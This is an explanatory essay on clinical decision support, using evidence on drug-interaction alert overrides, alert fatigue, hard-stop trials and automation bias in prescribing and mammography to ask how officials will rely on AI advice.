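# What clinical decision support tells us about how officials will use AI advice

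## Clinical decision support and how reliance on advice is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a prescription warning, a risk score, a marked image or a written recommendation. Hospitals have used it in some form since the 1970s, and the clinician usually has the final say. Governments now give computed advice to caseworkers, judges, soldiers and ministers, who usually have the final say too. The question is whether these officials will follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and what would make them more likely to do so. Hospitals can help answer this because their computers log each alert and what the prescriber did next, reviewers can use the patient's record to judge whether the advice was sound, and the clinicians are professionals whose mistakes can hurt someone. Laboratory research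 on AI advice mostly lacks such professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices.

### From drug alerts to chatbots

The oldest systems run on rules that people write. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces them to the 1970s, when they were slow, poorly connected to the rest of the hospital and often confined to academic projects. A typical if-then rule shows a warning if a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose chart lists a penicillin allergy. Such drug-safety warnings are now among the most common forms of decision support.

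Risk scores combine several measurements into an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. NHS England, which leads the public health service in England, describes a hospital system that uses the observations a nurse enters to flag a patient as at low, medium or high risk of deterioration. That system uses a rule, but later scores use machine learning, in which a computer finds the pattern in past records by itself. *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator*, a review of AI in infectious-disease medicine, gives the example of models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and notes that such models often performed poorly on patients from elsewhere.

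Image-reading software marks or grades a scan, for example by circling a suspected lung nodule on a chest CT for a radiologist to see. US law treats this software differently from software that gives allergy warnings. Under the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyses a medical image remains a medical device. Software that works from ordinary chart information can fall outside the device rules, but only if, among other conditions, the clinician can review the basis for its recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The legal test for chart-based software therefore already includes how its maker intends clinicians to rely on it.

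Chatbots are the newest form of clinical decision support. A family doctor can ask one about the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys and get back a paragraph with references. In 2020, Sutton and colleagues wrote that systems built on machine learning were not yet widely used. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of respondents used AI in their work, most commonly for documentation and summaries. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language medical site, reports a study of the chatbot of that name, which found that more than 950,000 US clinicians asked it 271 million questions in two and a half years. A third of the questions were about treatment.

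The form of the advice affects how easily researchers can measure whether someone followed it. A doctor who gets an allergy alert can either change the order or keep it. A chatbot's paragraph may contain six claims, four of them right, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### The four outcomes

When a clinician can only accept or reject advice, researchers can describe each case by whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it.

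| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Reliance is calibrated to the extent that cases fall under correct reliance and correct rejection. Most researchers call this "appropriate reliance".

Over-reliance covers two different mistakes. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor stops a drug the patient needs because an alert mistakenly reported an interaction. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked. To fit omissions into the table, one has to count the system's silence as advice that nothing is wrong. Both errors can come from automation bias, which *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring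 decisions, follows Mosier and colleagues in defining as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation. The review also recounts an experiment in which wrong suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of even very experienced mammogram readers.

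The table does not include trust. Trust is how a person feels about the adviser, while reliance is what the person does with the advice, and the two can easily differ. A junior doctor at three in the morning may distrust a dosing calculator but use it anyway because nobody else is awake to ask, while a senior colleague may praise the same calculator and never use it. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not reveal whether people rely on advice appropriately. A survey in which officials say they trust an AI adviser is therefore weak evidence of what they will do with its advice.

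### Why an override rate cannot show calibration

The easiest figure to extract from a hospital's computer is the override rate, the share of alerts after which the clinician went ahead with the original decision. It combines cases where the clinician wrongly rejected good advice (under-reliance) with cases where the clinician correctly rejected bad advice. An acceptance rate likewise combines correct acceptance of good advice with wrong acceptance of bad advice (over-reliance). Suppose two doctors each receive 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and each accepts 90. The first accepts all the right ones and rejects the 10 wrong ones, making no mistakes. The second accepts 80 right ones and all 10 wrong ones, making 20 mistakes, because 10 right recommendations were also rejected. Both doctors have the same acceptance rate.

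Filling in the table for real cases takes a lot of work. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse checked 382 medication alerts from a Seoul emergency department against the patients' records. Only 28 of the alerts suited the patient's condition, and physicians correctly overrode 340 of the other 354. The reviewers judged 92.4% of all responses appropriate, although the overall override rate of 92.9% looks like neglect on its own.

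That second percentage is also misleading, because it makes the physicians' judgement look better than it was. A physician who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 354 times out of 382, or 92.7%, slightly more often than the real physicians. The problem is visible only when the two rows of the table are read separately. Physicians rejected 96% of the unsound alerts but followed just 13 of the 28 sound ones. These counts are uncertain, because the team drew its sample from 20 alerts that physicians often override, and the reviewers' independent judgements of the physicians' responses agreed only fairly well.

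Even the definition of an override can greatly change the measured override rate. The computer's log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but in many of those cases the physician had cancelled the order and then entered it again. When the reviewers counted a repeat of the same order within 48 hours as an override, only 27 alerts still counted as not overridden. Errors of omission don't appear in any alert log, because in those cases there was no alert.

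A lower override rate does not necessarily mean better judgement either. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians there accepted 40% of alerts, far more than in Seoul, but reviewers found only 68.2% of a sample of the overrides appropriate, compared with 96% in Seoul. Some of the gap may be due to sampling, because the Harvard sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates.

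Experimenters have a further difficulty, which is that agreement is not reliance. If a doctor already thought the patient had influenza, a system that also suggests influenza has not obviously changed anything. Many experiments therefore record the person's own answer first, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that counts only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. It yields two scores:

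- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, the share in which the person holds firm.

Someone who always defers to the system scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows its advice scores the reverse. Calibrated reliance means a high score on both, which is why *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as harder to measure than reliance itself. Drug alerts suit these measures because the doctor's original order is a recorded first answer. There is no such record when a doctor consults a chatbot before forming a view.

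Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise the more basic objection that the table classifies people's decisions by whether the advice turned out to be right, which they could not know when deciding. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, her system is right 90% of the time, and she cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Her best policy is to always follow the system, but the table will then record every one of its errors as over-reliance on her part. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability of following the advice when it differs from one's own view, and compare it with what an ideal reasoner would do with the same information. They then separate the shortfall in results caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the shortfall caused by following it in the wrong cases.

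The objection is a good one, and the division is useful because the two problems have different remedies. Telling people how accurate a system is may correct how often they follow it, but it will not help them pick out its mistakes. The Seoul physicians seem to have had trouble picking out mistakes. By the reviewers' count, 354 alerts deserved an override and physicians overrode 355, almost exactly the right number, but they should have heeded 15 of those.

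### When ignoring a warning is sensible

Most of the Seoul alerts were wrong because fixed rules took no account of the individual patient. A much better system can still be wrong in most of its warnings if the thing it looks for is rare. Two properties describe how well a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly leaves alone. Take a condition present in 1% of patients, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients:

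- 10 patients have the condition. The test flags 9 and misses 1.
- 990 patients do not. The test clears 891 and wrongly flags 99.
- There are 108 warnings in all, of which 9 are true.

The positive predictive value, meaning the share of warnings that are true, is 9/108, or 8.3%. The test classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly and yet about eleven of every twelve warnings are false. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the condition:

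PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Many people, including physicians, find this result surprising. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of mammography with 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and 1% prevalence, where about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. They note that physicians asked for the predictive value often give the sensitivity instead. The predictive value also depends heavily on where the test is used. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, the 90/90 test produces 90 true warnings and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients, so half of its warnings are right, a much larger share than where the condition is rare.

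So a clinician who ignores most warnings may be behaving sensibly. Whether that is so depends on what is at stake as well as on the odds. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *B* the harm that acting on a true warning avoids, and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. The clinician should act when the expected harm avoided exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

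Rearranged, this means that acting is justified when *p* is above a threshold of 1 / (1 + *B*/*C*). Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, use the same formula for treatment and note that if the benefit is nine times the harm, treatment is justified above a probability of 10%. At that ratio, a warning with a predictive value of 8.3% falls just below the threshold. There are 11 false warnings for every true one, so acting on the warning is worthwhile only if the harm avoided when it is true is more than 11 times the loss when it is false. That may well be the case for a missed sepsis, but probably not for a mild drug interaction.

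The rule can also be used to infer what people value from what they do. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating diagnostic tests, considers a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy.

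A doctor who receives a warning can usually check it before deciding whether to act. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, one at which testing becomes worthwhile and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without further tests. The gap between them depends on how burdensome the test is. When checking is quick and harmless, even an 8% warning can be worth following up.

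Physicians seem to decide roughly this way. Djulbegovic and colleagues presented hypothetical patients with a lung clot or leukaemia to 41 respondents, nearly all practising physicians. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm, as the rule predicts. But a model that combined the calculation with anticipated regret fitted the answers better than the calculation alone, even though the survey had told respondents the calculated threshold. The survey was small and the patients were imaginary. Still, anyone who expects more blame for one kind of error than for the other has a reason to set a different threshold from the one that serves the patient, and this applies to officials too.

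### Four kinds of official

Officials differ in their circumstances at least as much as prescribers and surgeons do, so evidence about one group of officials may not hold for another.

Among officials, frontline caseworkers who decide on benefits, inspections or child-protection referrals are the closest match to doctors facing drug alerts, because they see many similar cases and receive flags or scores about them. The agency may learn whether a flag was right, but often only for the cases it chose to investigate.

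Judges may see a risk score when they decide on bail or a sentence. They handle cases one at a time and commonly have to give reasons, and lawyers and appeal courts scrutinize their decisions. If a judge detains a defendant whom the score rated dangerous, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released, so nobody can tell which row of the table the case belongs in.

Military operators decide whether an aircraft, vehicle or person is hostile, sometimes within seconds. The task resembles reading a marked scan, but either kind of mistake can kill people, and there may be no time to check.

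Ministers make few decisions of any one kind, and those decisions differ from one another. Advice such as an epidemic projection or a chatbot's answer tends to reach them through scientists and civil servants who have already selected and reworded it. Reliance is therefore shared by a group of people, any of whom may have accepted or discarded the computer-generated part before the minister saw it. Calculating a positive predictive value requires a series of comparable warnings, but a minister may face only one such warning in an entire career.

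## Drug-safety alerts that prescribers override

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic for someone already on warfarin. The ordering software compares the new drug with the patient's current ones, finds the pair on a stored list of known interactions and opens a pop-up that the doctor has to answer before doing anything else. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and keep the order as it is. Some systems then ask for a reason, often from a menu.

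The most common reasons prescribers give for overriding an alert are "will monitor" and that the patient has tolerated the drug before, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 observational studies. Both can be good reasons. A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs and checks the patient's clotting every few days has taken the warning seriously, although the log will show an override. But "will monitor" records only an intention. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found evidence of monitoring in just 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it, as Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng note in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (2019). The recorded reason may also be little more than a guess. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for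 *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), and one said nobody had explained how to respond to alerts, "so you just choose something that makes sense".

### How many overrides are wrong

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that covers 44 studies, estimates that prescribers override an average of 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. The 95% interval for that average is 73.0% to 86.7%. Rates in single studies varied more, from 55.4% to 95.7%, so a hospital cannot assume that its own rate will be near 80%.

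Part of that spread comes from how researchers count acceptance. Some count only what the prescriber clicks in the pop-up. Others also search the chart for later corrections, because a doctor may dismiss a warning and lower the dose ten minutes afterwards. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that had used both methods. Counting later corrections raised acceptance from 26% to 41% in one, from 40% to 66% in another and from 18% to 47% in the third. In the Seoul study, tracking orders after the pop-up lowered acceptance instead. Researchers who search the chart still can't tell whether the doctor would have lowered the dose without the warning.

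The share of overrides that were mistakes matters more, but it varies too much between studies to give a usable average. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of wrongly overridden alerts ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. In the studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 29.4% to 100% of overrides were judged appropriate. The type of alert explains some of this variation. For allergy alerts, the lowest share judged appropriate was 63.4%, while for interaction alerts the share ranged from 0% to 95%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

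Reviewers within a study nevertheless tended to agree on which overrides were appropriate. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.79 and 0.97. Members of a team were therefore applying the same criteria, but another team might have chosen different ones. Two of the studies cover 2009 to 2011, and in both, clinicians overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. One team judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate and the other 12%. Differences in criteria or sampling probably account for much of that gap, since the prescribing is unlikely to have differed so much. An agency that wants to know how often its staff wrongly reject AI advice would face the same difficulty, and would do well to define "wrongly" before anyone looks at the cases.

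### What counts as alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, meaning that prescribers who see too many unwarranted alerts become persistently less likely to respond to warranted ones. This is plausible, but researchers have rarely tested it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) looked for definitions of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review stated how to measure it, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

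Ray and colleagues point out that a high override rate does not by itself show alert fatigue. Prescribers who have stopped reading alerts would dismiss every type at about the same rate, and most of their inappropriate overrides would involve whichever type was most often relevant. In one study they discuss, override rates varied a lot by type, and interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides without having the highest override rate. Those prescribers may have been telling the types apart and underestimating one of them. Cutting the number of alerts helps prescribers who have stopped reading. But those who read an alert and underrate the danger need a plainer statement of how severe it is, and cutting alerts might remove a warning they needed.

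Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This definition is sensible but hard to apply. Reviewers have to judge whether responses were appropriate rather than count clicks, and they need records from before the fatigue set in, which a hospital that has used pop-up alerts for twenty years may not have.

### Why prescribers stop responding

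Prescribers might ignore alerts because they have too much work, because alerts pop up while they are busy with something else, because the same alerts keep coming back, or because most alerts are wrong. These explanations overlap, but they point to different fixes.

Most interactions on the lists do end without injury. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues had pharmacists review over 2,000 patient charts from five Australian hospitals. The pharmacists identified 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or 0.5%, harmed the patient. Under the threshold rule for acting on a warning, avoiding every such pair of drugs would be worthwhile only if the harm avoided were about 185 times as bad as having to change a prescription. This figure somewhat overstates the case for ignoring warnings, since some pairs may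 have done no harm only because somebody was watching the patient, but the base-rate problem recurs here in a severe form.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, set two of the other explanations against each other, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. If the cause were overload, acceptance should fall as work and uninformative alerts pile up. If it were desensitization, meaning that an alert loses its effect with exposure, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then decline. For reminders about care such as vaccinations and screening, they found that:

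- each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance;
- each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats about the same patient went with a 10% lower likelihood;
- the number of patients or visits a clinician had made no difference;
- six newly introduced reminders showed no pattern of decline.

So the number of alerts and their repetition seem to matter, but workload itself doesn't seem to. The result for desensitization is less certain, because Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. We also can't learn much about drug alerts from the New York data, because clinicians there accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further.

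Even the finding on repetition is not quite evidence of fatigue. A doctor who has already answered a reminder about a patient may learn nothing from seeing it again a month later, and may well be right to dismiss it.

Better evidence about timing and presentation comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which replaced its home-grown records system with a commercial one in 2015. The old system showed a warning as soon as the prescriber selected a drug, and the prescriber had to respond to each one separately. The new system showed the warnings in a batch when the prescriber signed the orders, and a single click could dismiss them all. Pop-up warnings about drug interactions rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders, while the share that prescribers accepted fell from 30.7% to 6.2%.

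Many of the added warnings were presumably less important, which would explain some of the drop. But acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For warfarin with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, it fell from 31.7% to 17.9%, though the combination was no safer than before. The hospital later switched off the least severe category of warnings, which halved the number of interaction pop-ups. Acceptance of the most severe warnings then rose from 9.1% to 12.7%. The number of warnings therefore had some effect, but such a small recovery suggests it was not the main cause, unless prescribers had by then permanently lost trust in the warnings.

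Clinicians' own accounts also point to bad timing. Some of the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed described opening a chart for one purpose and dismissing a prompt about something else. Others recognized an alert by its title or colours and closed it unread. One said that after a mistake they would pay attention for a while, then slip back into the old habit after a long enough run without trouble. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021), a Dutch nurse describes an allergy question that appears in the middle of a conversation with a patient. The nurse closes it to keep talking, and after enough repetitions no longer reads it. The hospital had been using the system for over two years, so the problem was not due to the system being new.

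### Tiers, pharmacists and shorter lists

The old system in Boston sorted drug interactions into three tiers. It blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted the prescriber for the middle tier and displayed the mildest as a note that needed no answer. An earlier version had interrupted for all three. After the hospital introduced the tiers, acceptance of middle-tier warnings rose from 10% to 29%. Acceptance of the top tier rose from 34% to 100%, but only because the software no longer allowed a refusal.

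The benefit of tiers is harder to find across hospitals. Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs from 39 articles and found no clear increase in acceptance with tiers, shortcuts for common corrections, or a requirement to give a reason. The systems differed in so many other ways that the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

Sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advises the prescriber, did stand out. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of advice from pop-ups that interrupted them and 61.6% of advice that reached them in other ways, most often through a pharmacist. The higher figure comes from only seven studies, and the pharmacists' alerts tended to concern antibiotic choice, doses for patients with failing kidneys and similar matters. Hussain and colleagues suggest that doctors are used to consulting pharmacists, that a colleague is more polite than a pop-up, and that pharmacists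 discard irrelevant alerts before contacting anyone. If the discarding explains the difference, doctors accept more advice because more of what reaches them is relevant (it has a higher positive predictive value), not because their judgement has improved.

Pharmacists' alerts have also done well on stronger measures of success than how often they are accepted. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts shown to pharmacists as they enter orders, includes a randomized trial of warnings that combine a drug order with laboratory results. Pharmacists who received the alerts let through inappropriate prescriptions for 33% of the relevant patient-drug combinations, compared with 49% for those who did not. In a before-and-after study in the same review, the rate at which patients received two dangerously interacting drugs fell from 21.3 to 14.7 per 10,000 prescriptions.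 Governments have a similar arrangement when a specialist screens computed advice before a decision maker sees it, and its value also depends on the specialist discarding the right items.

Whether prescribers accept an alert may depend on their profession, even when the alert is the same. Nurse practitioners in the New York clinics were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although both rates were low (0.9% and 0.2%).

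Hospitals can also shorten the list of drug combinations that trigger alerts. In a randomized trial, nine intensive care units in the Netherlands switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk combinations. Patients then received 12% fewer of those combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, after statistical adjustment. Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the trial compared a short list with a mixture of longer lists and no list. It is still some of the best evidence that fewer warnings can make prescribing safer, because it measured which drugs patients received rather than how often doctors accepted warnings.

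A long list of alerts can change prescribing without reducing the interactions that matter. *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm* (Young, Baysari and colleagues, 2026) examined opioid alerts in five Australian hospitals. The alerts reduced by 45% the odds that a patient had any potential opioid interaction, but the odds of an interaction that pharmacists judged clinically relevant did not fall (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.72 to 1.55, where 1 means no difference). Doctors had apparently responded to the warnings mostly by avoiding combinations that were not worth avoiding, which an acceptance rate would have counted as success.

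### Alerts that are hard to override

When prescribers keep ignoring a warning that matters, a hospital can make it difficult to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomized trial, published in 2010, of a warning against prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop". The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the block or to the hospitals' standard practice, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene.

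Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the blocked group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had waited for treatment they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though none of the four came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

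The trial's main measure could not have revealed the problem because it counted any order that the clinician did not repeat within ten minutes as a desired response, even if the patient urgently needed the drug and the doctor gave up. The block reduced under-reliance but created some over-reliance, and the 57.2% does not separate the two. Four known delays in 194 alerts is about 2%. Whether that is too many depends on how many serious bleeds the block prevented, and a trial with 342 alerts was far too small to measure that.

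Some patients need both drugs. About 300 a year were receiving them at the university's hospitals, and Strom said the combination can be warranted in people with HIV, for example. An outright block suits a combination that no patient needs. For any other combination, how well a block works depends on how well its designers foresaw the exceptions. Exceptions are harder to foresee in a fast-moving crisis than in routine prescribing, so the objection to blocking an official's decision is stronger than the objection to blocking a prescription.

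### The average effect on care

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials, most of them randomized, with 1.2 million patients. The trials covered many kinds of on-screen advice, including drug alerts and reminders about tests and vaccinations. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 7.6). For prescribing, the gain was 4.4 points. Since a median of 39.4% of patients in the control groups received the recommended care, more than half of patients would still not receive it with a typical system. In the 30 trials that also reported clinical endpoints, such as reaching a blood-pressure target, the median gain was 0.3 points.

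The top quarter of trials did far better, with gains of 10 to 62 points. Kwan and colleagues tested 18 features of the software but could not explain why. Gains were 4.8 points larger in trials where clinicians had to record a reason for declining the advice, and 4.4 points larger where they could carry out the recommended action from within the alert. But the confidence interval for recording a reason runs from 0.1 to 9.6, and with 18 comparisons one would expect about one to look significant by chance. Only 17 trials were designed with alert fatigue in mind. Their results were slightly better than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

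Newer pooled results for drug interactions are no more encouraging. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) found only eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of the intended change in prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 1.01 to 4.27) but did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they targeted (0.86, 0.56 to 1.34). Deaths were rare in both groups and somewhat more common with alerts, though chance could explain the difference. Studies of prescribing alerts in general mostly report better prescribing, but many are weak. Of the 13 randomized trials in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only two concealed the allocation, which prevents researchers from steering particular participants into one group.

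Holbrook and colleagues' intervals are too wide to rule out either a useful benefit or a real harm. The Australian chart review suggests a reason. If only one potential interaction in 186 injures anybody, even a perfect alert prevents few injuries, and a trial needs a very large number of patients to detect the effect. Two of the five hospitals in that study introduced interaction alerts with their new records system, and three introduced the system without them. Baysari and colleagues found that the alerts had no significant effect on clinically relevant interactions or on harm. They recommend that hospitals concentrate on a narrow range of alerts that take account of the patient's circumstances and target the interactions that hurt people.

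## Wrong advice that clinicians follow in prescribing and mammography

Doctors dismiss about four in five interaction alerts, but clinicians also follow wrong advice from computers, sometimes with the right answer in front of them. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a nurse who noticed that the screen of a hospital's automated drug cabinet disagreed with the patient's medication record, and believed the screen. The patient needed the epilepsy drug Dilantin but received the heart drug diltiazem. Staff found the mistake the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and pulse had dropped.

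In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies and made an early estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% interval 11% to 44%). Goddard's *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012) explains that this figure pools only four of the studies. In three of them, doctors read heart tracings with or without a computer's mistaken interpretation. The fourth hardly tested advice, since it compared nurses who checked drug infusions against computer-generated orders with nurses who used handwritten ones. Across the four, clinicians were wrong in 231 of 427 cases with the computer (54%) and in 172 of 407 without it (42%), so most of the errors would probably have happened anyway.

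Goddard considers the evidence clearer when a clinician starts with the right answer and switches to a wrong one after seeing the advice. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies that recorded it. The same systems also corrected mistakes. In one of the studies, 6% of answers went from right to wrong and 12% went from wrong to right. In another, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of answers went from right to wrong. The right-to-wrong figures are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was good, so they understate how often clinicians switch to a wrong answer when the advice is bad.

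Similar errors have affected patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in 10%.

### Missed errors and false alarms in simulated prescribing

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether drug alerts have this effect. In the study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each prescribed for nine invented patients on a mock ordering system. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine possible errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

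For three of the patients, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it warned only about the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it failed to warn about the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check each alert against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

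| Share of scenarios in which the student... | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

With wrong alerts, students made more errors of omission (missing a dangerous drug, 77.8%) than of commission (withholding a safe one, 64.3%). But even without alerts, they missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs, while they seldom withheld the safe one. Compared with no alerts, wrong alerts raised omissions by 28.7 percentage points and commissions by 56.9, so false warnings changed students' decisions more than missing warnings did. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because each scenario with wrong alerts contained both a false warning and a missing one. A student who removed a safe drug may have assumed that this was the error and stopped looking for another.

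The 8.3% in the table is under-reliance, since those students saw a correct alert and overrode it.

Per 100 scenarios, students made 56.5 of these two kinds of mistake without alerts, 13.6 with correct alerts and 142.1 with wrong ones. If a missed danger and a withheld drug count equally, alerts that were right in more than about two-thirds of scenarios would have done more good than harm. This assumes that students would rely on the alerts equally whatever their accuracy, which is doubtful. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on a system more as it becomes more accurate, and so get worse at catching its remaining failures.

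The experiment also varied the task's complexity, with three drugs and six pieces of information in simple scenarios and eight drugs and seventeen pieces in complex ones. In some simple scenarios, the software interrupted the student with a dose calculation. Neither complexity nor interruption significantly affected over-reliance, but this is weak evidence that a busy ward has no effect either. The complex scenarios were barely harder, since without alerts students missed 48.3% of the dangerous drugs in them and 45.8% in the simple ones. Interrupted students also found their half-finished orders still on the screen. Some of the studies that Goddard reviewed did find more reliance under heavy workload, though one found that harder cases made people look more closely.

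Being able to check the alerts helped the students little. They could open the reference with one click, and the researchers had told them to use it, yet they obeyed 64.3% of the false alerts. Many of those who rejected a false alert said the reference listed no such problem. In other research that Lyell and colleagues cite, people who verified less made more errors of commission, but some participants opened everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Making advice easy to check therefore doesn't guarantee that people will notice a mistake, even when they do check.

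The students obeyed most false alerts, whereas practising doctors override most alerts of any kind. This may be because the students had little experience of prescribing, had just heard that the alerts were highly accurate, and saw at most six of them. A hospital doctor may have seen thousands, most of them unhelpful. The same software could plausibly lead new users to rely on it too much and long-time users to rely on it too little. The override figures may also understate how much doctors over-rely on alerts, because they leave out errors of omission.

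### Wrong ratings and missing marks on mammograms

Experience with a task gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

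| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

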